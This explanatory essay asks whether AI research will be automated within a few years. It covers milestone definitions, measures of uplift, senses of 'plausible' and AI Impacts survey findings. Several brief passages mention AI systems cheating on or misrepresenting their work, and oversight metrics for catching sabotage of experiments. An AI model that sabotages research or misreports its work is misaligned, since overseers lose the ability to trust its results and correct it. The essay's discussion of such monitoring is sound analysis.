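# Will AI research be automated within a few years, and what makes such a claim plausible?

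## What would count as automating AI research?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of making AI systems more capable: choosing research questions, designing and running experiments, writing code, training models and judging the results. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now openly pursue it. The idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence". *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) cites Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would "converse with each other to sharpen their wits".

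Automating AI research matters because it could create a feedback loop, in which an AI system helps to build a better system, which then does better research. Some researchers expect this loop to end in an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. Others doubt that AI systems will take over the research in the near future. Owen notes that researchers' predictions of how long it will be until machines do every task of an AI researcher range from years to centuries.

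Some of that spread comes from real disagreement about the technology, and some comes from loose wording. People use "automated AI research" to mean a model that writes most of a company's code, a system that makes human researchers unnecessary, or a jump in the speed of progress. In the strict sense, full automation means that AI systems do all of the work without human help, at least as well as the best human researchers.

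### From an idea to a trained model

An AI research project might aim to reduce the computation a language model needs to process long documents. Most such models use a component called attention to relate every word in a text to every other word, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. A researcher might suspect that the model could skip most of those links and perform almost as well. This technique is called sparse attention, and one of the people Owen interviewed had spent at least a month building variants of it.

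*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, divides AI research into six phases: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. First, someone has to decide that developing attention that needs less compute is a better use of the team's limited chips than alternatives such as improving the training data. In the Design phase, the team plans which links to drop, which model to compare against, and how large a loss of quality would make them abandon the idea.

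Building the experiment is almost entirely engineering. Someone fits the new attention mechanism into the existing code, writes the tests, prepares the data and hunts for bugs. Running the experiment is also mostly engineering, because it involves spreading the training over many machines and watching for faults. However, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that large training runs require rules of thumb and on-the-fly interventions.

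Suppose the sparse model scores worse than the old one. The team has to work out whether the problem is the idea or the code. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps, raise the same problem. One of Owen's interviewees said that when an agent reports that a method failed, the researcher cannot tell whether the method is useless or the agent made a mistake. If the sparse model scores well, the team must decide whether to use sparse attention in the company's next large training run, where an error costs far more. Small tests are an imperfect guide to large runs. Another interviewee said that some training methods had never worked on small models but do work on large ones. Colleagues read the write-up and argue about it, the large run goes ahead, and it produces a new model that contains this change and many others.

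Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the same work into engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which covers choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Forecasters call skill at research "research taste". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of AI progress, uses the term to mean being good at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

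The two kinds of work take very different amounts of time. Owen spoke to eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities in 2024, when coding assistants were much weaker than they are now. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, and this work remained a core part of their jobs as they became more senior. Planning and forming hypotheses were just as important but seemed to go quickly. Owen also showed them sample tasks, such as adding sparse attention to an existing model and measuring the result. Six of the eight thought a system that could do such tasks alone would automate a substantial fraction of their working hours. One estimated 60%, while another said it would save hours or days in a project of several months.

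Their forecasts for the following five years differed as widely. Two expected agents to implement whole experiments from plain-language descriptions, two expected modest help, and the other four fell in between. The two optimists have been the closest so far. By 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, though not at choosing goals. Eight interviews are weak evidence about the profession, but they show how the word "most" can mislead. A system could take over most of the hours of work in the sparse-attention project without making any of the choices that determine its outcome.

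### The milestones

The lowest rung is AI assistance. No agreed threshold marks it, but Epoch AI offers a scale. Its staff broke the six phases into more than sixty tasks, because O\*NET, the standard American catalogue of jobs and their tasks, describes computer research too broadly to be of use. They then rated each task by how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
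| 1 | Helps occasionally, with lookups or polishing |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close human direction |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Works from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Ratings of 1 to 3 are assistance in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are subjective, and that a list based on how people work would miss any progress AI systems made in a very different way.

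The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" milestone is a system that can replace a project's entire coding staff. If a present-day AI company replaced all its human coders with the system and let it use 5% of the company's computing power, work would have to go as fast as it would with human coders who had no AI tools. This is a lower bar than matching the company's current pace, since its coders do have AI tools. It is also far lower than the same forecasters' earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder". For that, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* required an AI system to do the coding work at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer, so a forecast date for one milestone should not be used for the other.

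OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a different milestone, the "automated research intern", as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. Its work is broader than the automated coder's, because a research task can include running an experiment and reading its results. The standard is looser, because the definition sets no success rate, doesn't limit how often a person may step in, and doesn't require that the system be able to replace even one employee. An automated research intern can therefore arrive before an automated coder. By its own measurements, OpenAI had such an intern by September 2026, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Its next goal, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, would also work under human supervision.

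The AI Futures Project also defines a superhuman AI researcher. This system must qualify as an automated coder, and its research taste must equal that of a staff in which every researcher is as skilled as the company's best one. It may use 1% of the company's computing power to match that taste. The project considers human researchers obsolete at that point.

Full automation is close to this but slightly broader in scope. The AI Futures Project tracks two skills, coding and taste, whereas Epoch AI's list also includes jobs like keeping large clusters of chips working. Some tasks may disappear; AI systems may not need to write summary memos for one another, for example. Anthropic describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and calls this recursive self-improvement.

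### Code share, task share, uplift and acceleration

Companies and forecasters report four quantities that sound alike. The share of code is the fraction of new lines that AI wrote. The share of tasks is the fraction of tasks on a given list that AI completes. Uplift is how much more productive people become by using AI, and acceleration is an increase in how fast AI capabilities improve, whatever the cause.

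A hypothetical team shows how they can differ. The team has 2,000 working hours a month. Each experiment consists of ten tasks and takes 100 hours of human work, 50 on code and 50 on everything else. The company's chips allow 20 experiments a month, which is also as many as the team has hours for. The team then starts using an AI system that writes 90% of the code. People still have to review that code, so the coding hours fall only by half, and only one task in ten is done without a person. Later the company doubles its number of chips.

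| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and twice the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of tasks completed by AI alone | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Human hours per experiment | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Uplift | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Experiments per month | 20 | 20 | about 27 |
| Speed of progress | 1 | 1 | about 1.33 |

(The last row assumes that progress is proportional to the number of experiments, which is crude: people might spend the hours they save on choosing better ones.)

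In the middle column, the share of code written by AI has gone from zero to 90%, but progress has not sped up. If a fraction *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the uplift in total output per hour is a factor of 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*). With *s* at one half and *k* at 2, that is 1.33. Even if the code took no human time, the factor could not pass 2, because the other 50 hours of work would remain. The right-hand column shows how hard it is to assign credit. The team sped up only when it had both AI and more chips. More chips without AI would have left it at 20 experiments, for lack of hours, and AI without more chips left it at 20 as well.

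Real companies face the same difficulty. OpenAI says its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but it expects overall progress to lag behind both. It adds that its computing power also grew over the period. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026. The company warns that counting lines measures quantity over quality, and that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

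Uplift can also mean a gain in either speed or value, which METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked about separately in a survey. Speed is the difference in how long a task takes, and value is what the person, the team or its leadership would find worthwhile. The two differ when people take on extra tasks only because AI does them quickly. A researcher who makes forty charts in the time that two used to take has a speed uplift of 20 on charts, but may not understand the experiment any better. Individual gains also do not add up to a faster company. METR attached this caution to staff estimates at Anthropic in a later investigation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

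### Capability, use and faster progress

Many predictions involve three separate events: an AI system becomes able to do the research, a company hands the research over to it, and progress speeds up. These can happen in any order, and any of them can happen without the others. A company may have a capable system and still require a person to approve each large experiment. It may hand work to a system that does it somewhat worse than people, because the system is cheaper. And progress can speed up long before any system can do the whole job. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and objected that the company's argument had overlooked this last possibility. In the later investigation, Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research there mainly as an assistant, with little fully autonomous work, as Infobae reported. This gave the objection some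 support.

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, which can be grouped fairly well by the event they measure. Two concern capability. The first is performance on research tasks, such as replicating a paper or picking the more promising of several ideas. The second compares AI systems alone, people alone, and the two together on the same tasks, and if the mixed team does best, people are still contributing something.

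Seven metrics bear on use:

- what staff report about their own use of AI and its benefits
- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run
- how researchers divide their time, as tracking software records it
- the number of researchers and the spread of their performance
- how the company divides its computing power among activities
- spending on computing as a share of all research spending
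- which actions AI systems may take without a person's approval

Only one metric, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score, measures progress alone. If reaching that score takes half as much computing power this year as last year, efficiency has doubled. The remaining four concern human oversight of the research: how often a company's controls catch an AI system instructed to sabotage experiments, whether models tend to misbehave in tests, how many defects turn up in AI-made work, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research.

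Each of these metrics can mislead by itself. Existing tests focus heavily on software engineering and have clearer goals than real research, and some of their answers may have leaked into models' training data. A company's headcount can fall because it is short of money, and its spending on computing can rise because chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend considering them together, but few of these metrics are public. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. It also found that outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release.

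Two people can agree about every fact and still give different dates for the automation of AI research, because they mean different things by it. One says 2028, meaning that some system will be able to carry out a project like the one on sparse attention from start to finish. The other says 2034, meaning that a leading company will have stopped relying on human researchers. If companies take six years to trust such a system, both are right. Published dates have the same problem. OpenAI is aiming for March 2028, while *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) gives a date about four years later. A person could believe both, because OpenAI's date is a target for a system under human supervision, and METR's is a forecast of almost complete automation, from a model that does not treat taste and engineering as separate skills.

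### A question with an answer

A forecast can be checked later only if it names the actor, the task, the standard of success, the human help allowed and the deadline. For full automation, the standard is the hardest part to write. Comparing the AI system with a team of the best researchers using that same system is a fairer test than comparing it with people who work without AI, because a mixed team might outperform the AI alone. If the researchers add nothing, no human contribution is needed. Such a test would be expensive, and a company might have the capability but never run the test, in which case the answer would be "no". A question about capability alone would avoid that result, but nobody outside the company could settle it.

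Will Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI complete a test by 31 December 2031 in which one of its AI systems, working alone, does AI research at least as well as a human team using the same system? The team must have at least twenty members, whom the company names as its best researchers. Both sides start from the same language model and have six months and equal computing power to improve it. The AI system must choose its own research questions, design and run the experiments, write the code, train the new model and decide which results to trust. People may set its initial goal and computing budget, repair hardware, and halt the work for safety, but the system fails if they instruct it, correct it or make choices for it in any other way. It succeeds if its final model's average score is at least as high as the human team's on tests that an outside evaluator chose beforehand and kept secret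 from both sides. The answer is "yes" if that evaluator, with access to the full logs, publishes a report confirming the AI system's success by 30 June 2032, and "no" otherwise.

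## When is an outcome plausible rather than merely possible?

We may not know until June 2032 whether AI research will be automated within a few years. In the meantime, many people settle for calling it "plausible", which falls somewhere in the wide range between "possible" and "likely". Calling an outcome possible commits a speaker to almost nothing, since a fair coin could land heads fifty times in a row, while calling it likely means the odds are better than even. Urueña López (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, noted that even people who build scenarios of future technologies do not agree on what "plausible" means, although they require their scenarios to be plausible.

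People use "plausible" in at least three senses. They may mean that an outcome's probability is above some minimum, that someone can give a coherent account of how it would come about, or that nothing known rules it out. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, imagined a race between ten horses, one of which has three legs. Nothing rules out a win for that horse, since the other nine could collide at the first bend, but the chance is tiny. Its win is therefore plausible if the word means "coherently explained" or "not ruled out", but not if it means "probable enough".

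### A minimum probability

In March 1951, Kent, an American intelligence official, and his colleagues had to judge whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. They wrote that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds they had in mind, and was shaken when Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

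Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text what probability they had in mind. Their answers ran from about 20% to 80%. About twenty experts had worked on the draft, and the board had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on what it meant. The attack never came, but that did not show who was right, because odds of 65 to 35 in favor of an attack still leave a 35% chance that it won't happen.

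Kent and a colleague tried to fix the problem by assigning numbers to words. Their first chart had eleven grades, which implied more precision than their evidence could support, so they cut it to five. Some colleagues liked the chart, some laughed at it, and others argued that it gave language a false precision. A later survey by David Wark, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other terms. Kent gave up trying to establish an agreed vocabulary.

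Official bodies have since adopted several scales that match words to probabilities. Intelligence Community Directive 203, a 2015 standard for American intelligence analysts, gives a range of probabilities for each of seven terms. British analysts use a similar "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses its own scale in its reports. The table compares the main terms with Kent's.

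| Kent | US directive | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95–100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |
| | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Probable, 63–87% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Chances about even, 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
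| Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an American or British intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. The British term "realistic possibility" is probably the easiest to misread. It means a 40–50% chance, but someone who knows the phrase only from conversation might assume a much lower figure, as the State Department did with "serious possibility".

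None of these scales includes "plausible", though a forecaster could add it, for example as anything above 5%. Dahlman (2024) supports this approach in *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*. He distinguishes twelve meanings of the word in statements about legal evidence and argues, against other scholars, that probability can capture them all. With numbers, two people can compare their estimates, and anyone can check over many forecasts whether events rated at 10% happen about one time in ten.

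It is hard to say how probable an outcome must be to count as plausible. Most people would ignore a 1% chance of rain but refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. The minimum probability depends on the stakes, so people with the same forecast can disagree about whether the outcome is plausible.

Whether an outcome counts as plausible also depends on how narrowly someone describes it. Suppose a forecaster gives full automation of AI research a 30% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2037, spread evenly at 3% a year. If the threshold for plausibility is 5%, arrival in that decade is plausible, but arrival in any particular year is not. A sceptic could make any forecast count as implausible by asking about a short enough period, such as a single month.

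A single probability also doesn't show how much its author knows. Someone who has watched a ten-sided die land thousands of times can confidently give each face 10%, while someone asked about a technology that has never existed may also answer 10%, then change it to 40% after one conversation. Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, conclude from a literature review that plausibility combines likelihood with a judgement about the knowledge behind it. They recommend stating both, and giving a range of probabilities where a single figure would be too exact. The official scales already allow for this. IPCC authors rate their confidence separately from likelihood, and American analysts must not put the two in the same sentence.

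### A coherent account

Scenario planners describe several contrasting futures so that an organisation can test its plans against each one. Many deliberately avoid assigning probabilities to these futures. The oil company Shell avoided doing so in the 1970s and 1980s, on the grounds that probabilities require a complete list of possible outcomes, and a list can't include outcomes nobody has thought of.

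*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method of scenario planning, called Intuitive Logics. Participants list the forces that bear on a question and link them into clusters of causes and effects. For each cluster, they choose the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible. They then pick the two clusters that matter most and are most uncertain, combine their outcomes in a two-by-two grid, and write a story for each cell.

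For AI research, one cluster might determine how well AI systems learn to choose experiments, and another how many chips companies can buy. The grid would give four futures. In one, AI systems have excellent judgement but too few chips to test their ideas, so progress stays slow. In another, chips are plentiful but people still choose every experiment. Neither story needs a probability, and each describes developments a company can watch for, which a forecast of 20% alone does not.

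Coherence is a weak test, though, as the three-legged horse shows, and scenario planners usually require more. Wiek and colleagues, in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), call a scenario sufficiently plausible when it has enough supporting evidence to be "occurrable". Ramírez and Selin, in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014), argue that planners don't have to choose between plausibility and probability, and recommend combining them in various ways.

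People may be unable to keep probability out of the exercise anyway. Derbyshire and colleagues showed 264 graduates diagrams of the causes behind British house prices and deaths from COVID-19. They gave everyone the current figures and asked for a high and a low value some months ahead, requesting "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values depending on the group. If the word "plausible" frees people from thinking about probability, it should produce much wider ranges than "probable".

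The "probable" and "plausible" groups gave similar ranges. For house prices, the gap between the high and low values averaged roughly £76,000 in the "probable" group and £91,000 in the "plausible" group, compared with about £193,000 in the "surprising" group. For COVID-19 deaths, the experiment found no reliable difference between "probable" and "plausible". The participants were not experts, and they worked alone online for about twenty minutes, whereas a real exercise can take a group several days.

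A questionnaire at the end gave the coherent-account view some support. Among people asked what "plausible" meant, three statements tended to go together: that the causes fit, that the story is compelling, and that nothing might block the outcome. Statements about likelihood formed a separate group. These people seem to have had an idea of plausibility distinct from likelihood, though it had little effect on the numbers they gave. Among those asked about "surprising" outcomes, the two groups of statements merged into one.

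### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

A compelling story can also mislead. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second probability should be lower, because relations could also be suspended without an invasion. But in their 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, they reported that the typical estimate was 0.47% for the two events together and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

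Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. An invasion gives the two countries a reason to break off relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. Each added detail can make a story more convincing, but it is also another thing that has to come true.

Scenarios of automated AI research can also sound more likely than they are, because each step is likely on its own. Suppose that full automation within five years requires five things: AI systems learn to complete engineering projects that take people months, they learn to choose good experiments, companies obtain enough chips to run the experiments, managers come to trust the systems' results, and no law or accident stops the work. If each step has an 80% chance and the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

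But these steps are probably not independent. A system that can complete long engineering projects is more likely to choose experiments well, and managers would have more reason to trust it. Suppose there is a 75% chance that current training methods keep improving, and that each step has a 95% chance of happening if they do and a 35% chance if they don't. Each step still has an overall chance of 80%, but if the steps are otherwise independent, the chance of all five rises to about 58%. Depending on how the steps are related, the chance of all five could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 80% if the steps all succeed or fail together, and zero if exactly one step fails in every case, with each equally likely to be the one that fails.

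There may be other routes. Managers who never come to trust the results might still hand over the research because a competitor has already done so. If the first route has a 33% chance of working, and some other route has a 20% chance of working if the first fails, the overall chance is about 46%.

The number of steps is partly the writer's choice as well. Someone who divides the same story into ten steps and still gives each one 80% will get about 11%. Smaller steps should have higher probabilities, but it's easy to forget to raise them. Multiplying is a useful check when someone treats a single detailed route as likely, but it doesn't give the probability of the outcome unless the list covers every route.

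The philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls a further difficulty "plausibility squared". The later steps of a scenario take place in a world that is itself only plausible. Whether managers in 2029 would let AI systems choose a company's experiments depends on what those systems are like. Nobody has seen them, so the 80% estimate for that step is a judgement about how an imagined company would use them.

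### Not ruled out by what is known

What people already know is sometimes enough to rule out an outcome. If someone predicts that a company will train a model next month on more electricity than the world generates, we can refute the prediction with simple arithmetic, however good the story. This account works well for rejecting outcomes, but it does little to separate the ones that remain, which include the three-legged horse and the fifty heads in a row.

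It also implies that the less a person knows, the more outcomes count as plausible, since someone who knows nothing about chips has no grounds for rejecting any claim about them. To avoid this, the standard has to be what people who have studied the subject know. An official or popular view is not enough. *When to dismiss an alternative hypothesis or theory?* (2023) points out that there is often considerable pressure to dismiss alternatives to a mainstream account, sometimes by calling them conspiracy theories. Most experts expect automation later than 2031, which is evidence against an earlier date but does not rule one out.

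Hopster, writing about how moral values might change, argues that futurists should exclude possibilities that have no serious chance of coming true. He adds that there has been little thought about exactly what the requirement should be. A "serious chance" sounds like a probability again, so even a modest version of this account may depend partly on the first.

### Live possibilities

There are too many plausible outcomes for anyone to plan for all of them. In his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*, the philosopher William James called a hypothesis "live" if it strikes the person considering it as a real possibility, and "dead" if it doesn't. His example was belief in the Mahdi, an Islamic redeemer, which he expected to be live for an Arab audience but not for his American one. He measured how live a hypothesis was by a person's willingness to act on it.

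For James, whether an idea was live depended on the person considering it. A live idea could still be false, and a person could find a hypothesis dead out of habit or ignorance. Someone deciding what to plan for needs a standard that does not depend on what feels real to them. By that standard, a plausible outcome is live if it is near enough and important enough that present decisions should allow for it.

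The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but that is too far off to affect anyone's decisions this year. A small rise in the price of office software is plausible in the near future, but few people need to plan for it. Full automation of AI research by 2031 would happen soon and have major consequences. A government drafting rules on what AI companies must report might write them differently if it took that date seriously, and a student about to start a five-year doctorate in machine learning might change their plans.

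An outcome can be worth taking seriously without being likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, compares forecasts of advanced AI with the contingencies that defence planners consider. Planners prepare a response to an attack even if they disagree about how probable it is. Which preparations are worth their cost is a separate question.

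Kent wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible" for a similar purpose. They would use it, without adjectives, for important outcomes whose odds they could not estimate, and readers would take it as a cue to prepare. He also saw that if analysts called too many trivial things possible, readers would pay less attention to the word. Using "live" for too many trivial outcomes could have the same effect.

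Whether an outcome is a live possibility is a separate question from whether companies are actively pursuing it. OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, which shows where the company is putting its effort but is weaker evidence that it will succeed. Alchemists failed to turn lead into gold by chemical means despite centuries of effort. A pandemic, meanwhile, can be a live possibility even though nobody is trying to cause one. Pursuit makes an outcome more likely when the main obstacle is a shortage of money, people or attention. That may be true for some parts of AI research but not others.

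### Four tests

Each account captures something that the others miss. The four tests below are a synthesis of them, not a published standard:

1. Someone has stated a route from the present to the outcome, in steps that others can dispute.
2. The route fits the evidence, including the evidence that counts against it.
3. No known obstacle rules the outcome out by the date given.
4. The date has a justification of its own, separate from the reasons for expecting the outcome at all.

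The three-legged horse fails the second test, because nothing about the other nine horses suggests that they will collide. An outcome can pass all four tests and still be very unlikely. A particular ticket winning next week's lottery passes them all, though its chance may be one in millions. Someone who calls an outcome plausible should still give a probability, or at least a range.

The fourth test, and the easiest to overlook, is whether evidence supports the predicted date. A good argument that AI systems will eventually do all AI research is compatible with that happening in 2029 or in 2070. The date needs other evidence, such as a measured rate of improvement. Without it, a forecaster can become confident that automation will happen soon only because they are confident that it will happen eventually.

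Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, offers a compact case for near-term automation in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He asks readers to accept four premises:

- AI research consists substantially of work such as optimising complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces through which people use models.
- A great deal of this work comes down to software engineering.
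- AI models are reaching quite high levels of human competence.
- The leaders and staff of the top companies are serious about automating research in the near term, and truthful when they say that AI writes a large fraction of their code.

Ball says these premises together mean that "automated AI research of some form or another will happen soon". The first two outline a route in which AI systems master software engineering and can then do much of AI research. The other two are about evidence. The conclusion is modest, and the premises make a good case for it. A system that handles many research tasks under supervision would be automated research of some form, and OpenAI already claims to have one.

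The premises make a weaker case for full automation, because they support automating "a great deal" of the work rather than all of it, and none covers the research taste needed to choose good experiments. To reach full automation by this route, AI systems would have to improve in taste as well as engineering, or make up for weaker taste by running many more experiments.

The premises also omit obstacles. Ball discusses diminishing returns later in the essay, but as a reason automated research might speed up progress less than people hope, not as an obstacle to automation itself. The only premise about timing is the companies' near-term goal. A sincere goal is some evidence about a date, since the people who set it know their own systems, but companies often miss their targets. Ball considers the debate over whether automation will happen largely settled. That is fair if the claim is that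 research will be automated in "some form or another", but premature if it is that human researchers will have nothing left to contribute.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that people should "expect" much more substantial automation over the next few years, and that even full automation in that time "should be taken seriously". Expecting something means thinking it likely, but taking it seriously may require only a modest chance and high stakes. The second phrase is therefore close to calling full automation a live possibility.

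The paper gives no probability for this outcome, so readers have to guess what the phrase means, as the State Department did in 1951. One person might take it to mean 10%, and another 60%. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the wording doesn't show whether they would all give similar odds. They may have agreed on the phrase while having different odds in mind, as the members of Kent's board did.

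Another sentence in the paper sounds more like a formal claim of plausibility. It describes "a coherent pathway", consistent with the existing evidence, to an intelligence explosion driven by better software. The sentence is not about whether AI systems will take over all of the research, so someone could accept that such a pathway exists once research is fully automated and still doubt that full automation will arrive within a few years.

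Their case for automation itself meets the tests fairly well. They argue that there is a route to it because AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, automating it would give a company a major competitive advantage, and AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff work. As evidence, they report that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from tasks that took experts seconds in 2023. They also report contrary evidence: GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, and AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work.

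These failures count against any claim that AI research is already fully automated. Ruling out full automation by 2031 would require showing that AI systems cannot overcome them by then, and a failure in 2026 does not show that. Rapid progress does not show that they will overcome them, either. The third test is only whether an obstacle is decisive, and a serious weakness can lower the odds without being decisive.

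Chan, Winter and colleagues base the date on METR's measurements of the length of task that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. This length doubled about every seven months at first, and about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, AI systems will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The paper calls such extrapolations tentative. They support the date separately from the reasons for expecting such systems eventually, but only for months-long projects, and people may still have to decide which projects to start and which results to trust. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the remaining doublings would take more than twice as long, but the reasons for expecting such systems eventually would be as strong as before.

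## What have AI Impacts' surveys asked, and what did researchers answer?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its best-known question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the latest one. Both dates are for all human work rather than AI research alone, and rewording the question moved the answers by decades.

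Before AI Impacts' surveys, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, because some people worried that machine intelligence would arrive within decades while others dismissed it as science fiction. Their respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). AI Impacts instead writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues.

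### Who answered

In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI's dangers. Respondents receive about $50 each.

AI Impacts collected the answers to its fourth survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

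The table shows when each survey's combined forecast reached 50%. The last column comes from a second version of the question, which asked about occupations instead of tasks.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

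(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for tasks as 2059, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and some accounts still use that figure.)

The forecast date for tasks hardly moved for six years. A separate survey of 296 researchers in 2019 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) also gave 2060. The date then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The wider pool of respondents does not explain the change, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.

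Between 2016 and 2022, however, the forecast date for occupations moved 28 years later. The 2016 survey also asked about 18 narrower tasks, and for 15 of them researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than researchers had in 2016. The surveys therefore show a sharp shift toward earlier dates after 2022 in the broadest forecasts, rather than a steady shift in all of them.

### The job of an AI researcher

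The question closest to full automation of AI research is part of the occupation version, which 774 people answered in 2023. AI Impacts told them to count an occupation as fully automatable once machines could do it without help, better and at a lower cost than "human workers". It then asked when four jobs would meet that definition: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Respondents had to consider what would be feasible, regardless of adoption. This standard is a little lower than full automation because it compares machines with workers in general rather than the best ones.

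Grace and colleagues plot the date by which respondents expected the job of "AI researcher" to be automated, but their main text describes only how that date changed between surveys. Respondents in 2023 gave an earlier date than those in 2022, by about 25 years according to AI Impacts. AI researcher was the only one of the four jobs for which the 2023 date was also earlier than the 2016 one. More people skipped this question than any other, but 90% of those who saw it answered.

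The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, pointed out that the 2023 answers put about two human generations between the automation of AI research and the automation of all jobs. Counting back two generations of 25 to 30 years from 2116, the date for all jobs, gives very roughly 2060 for AI researchers. That is more than a decade after the date for every task. The two dates would be inconsistent if the same people gave both, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do an AI researcher's work. But different respondents answered the two versions of the question, and the conflict between their answers is part of a larger problem with the wording.

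Respondents expected parts of the job to be automated much sooner. They gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 it would be feasible for an AI system to download a language model and fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose) without help. The survey counted a narrower task like this as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, should it choose to.

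### Would automated research speed up progress?

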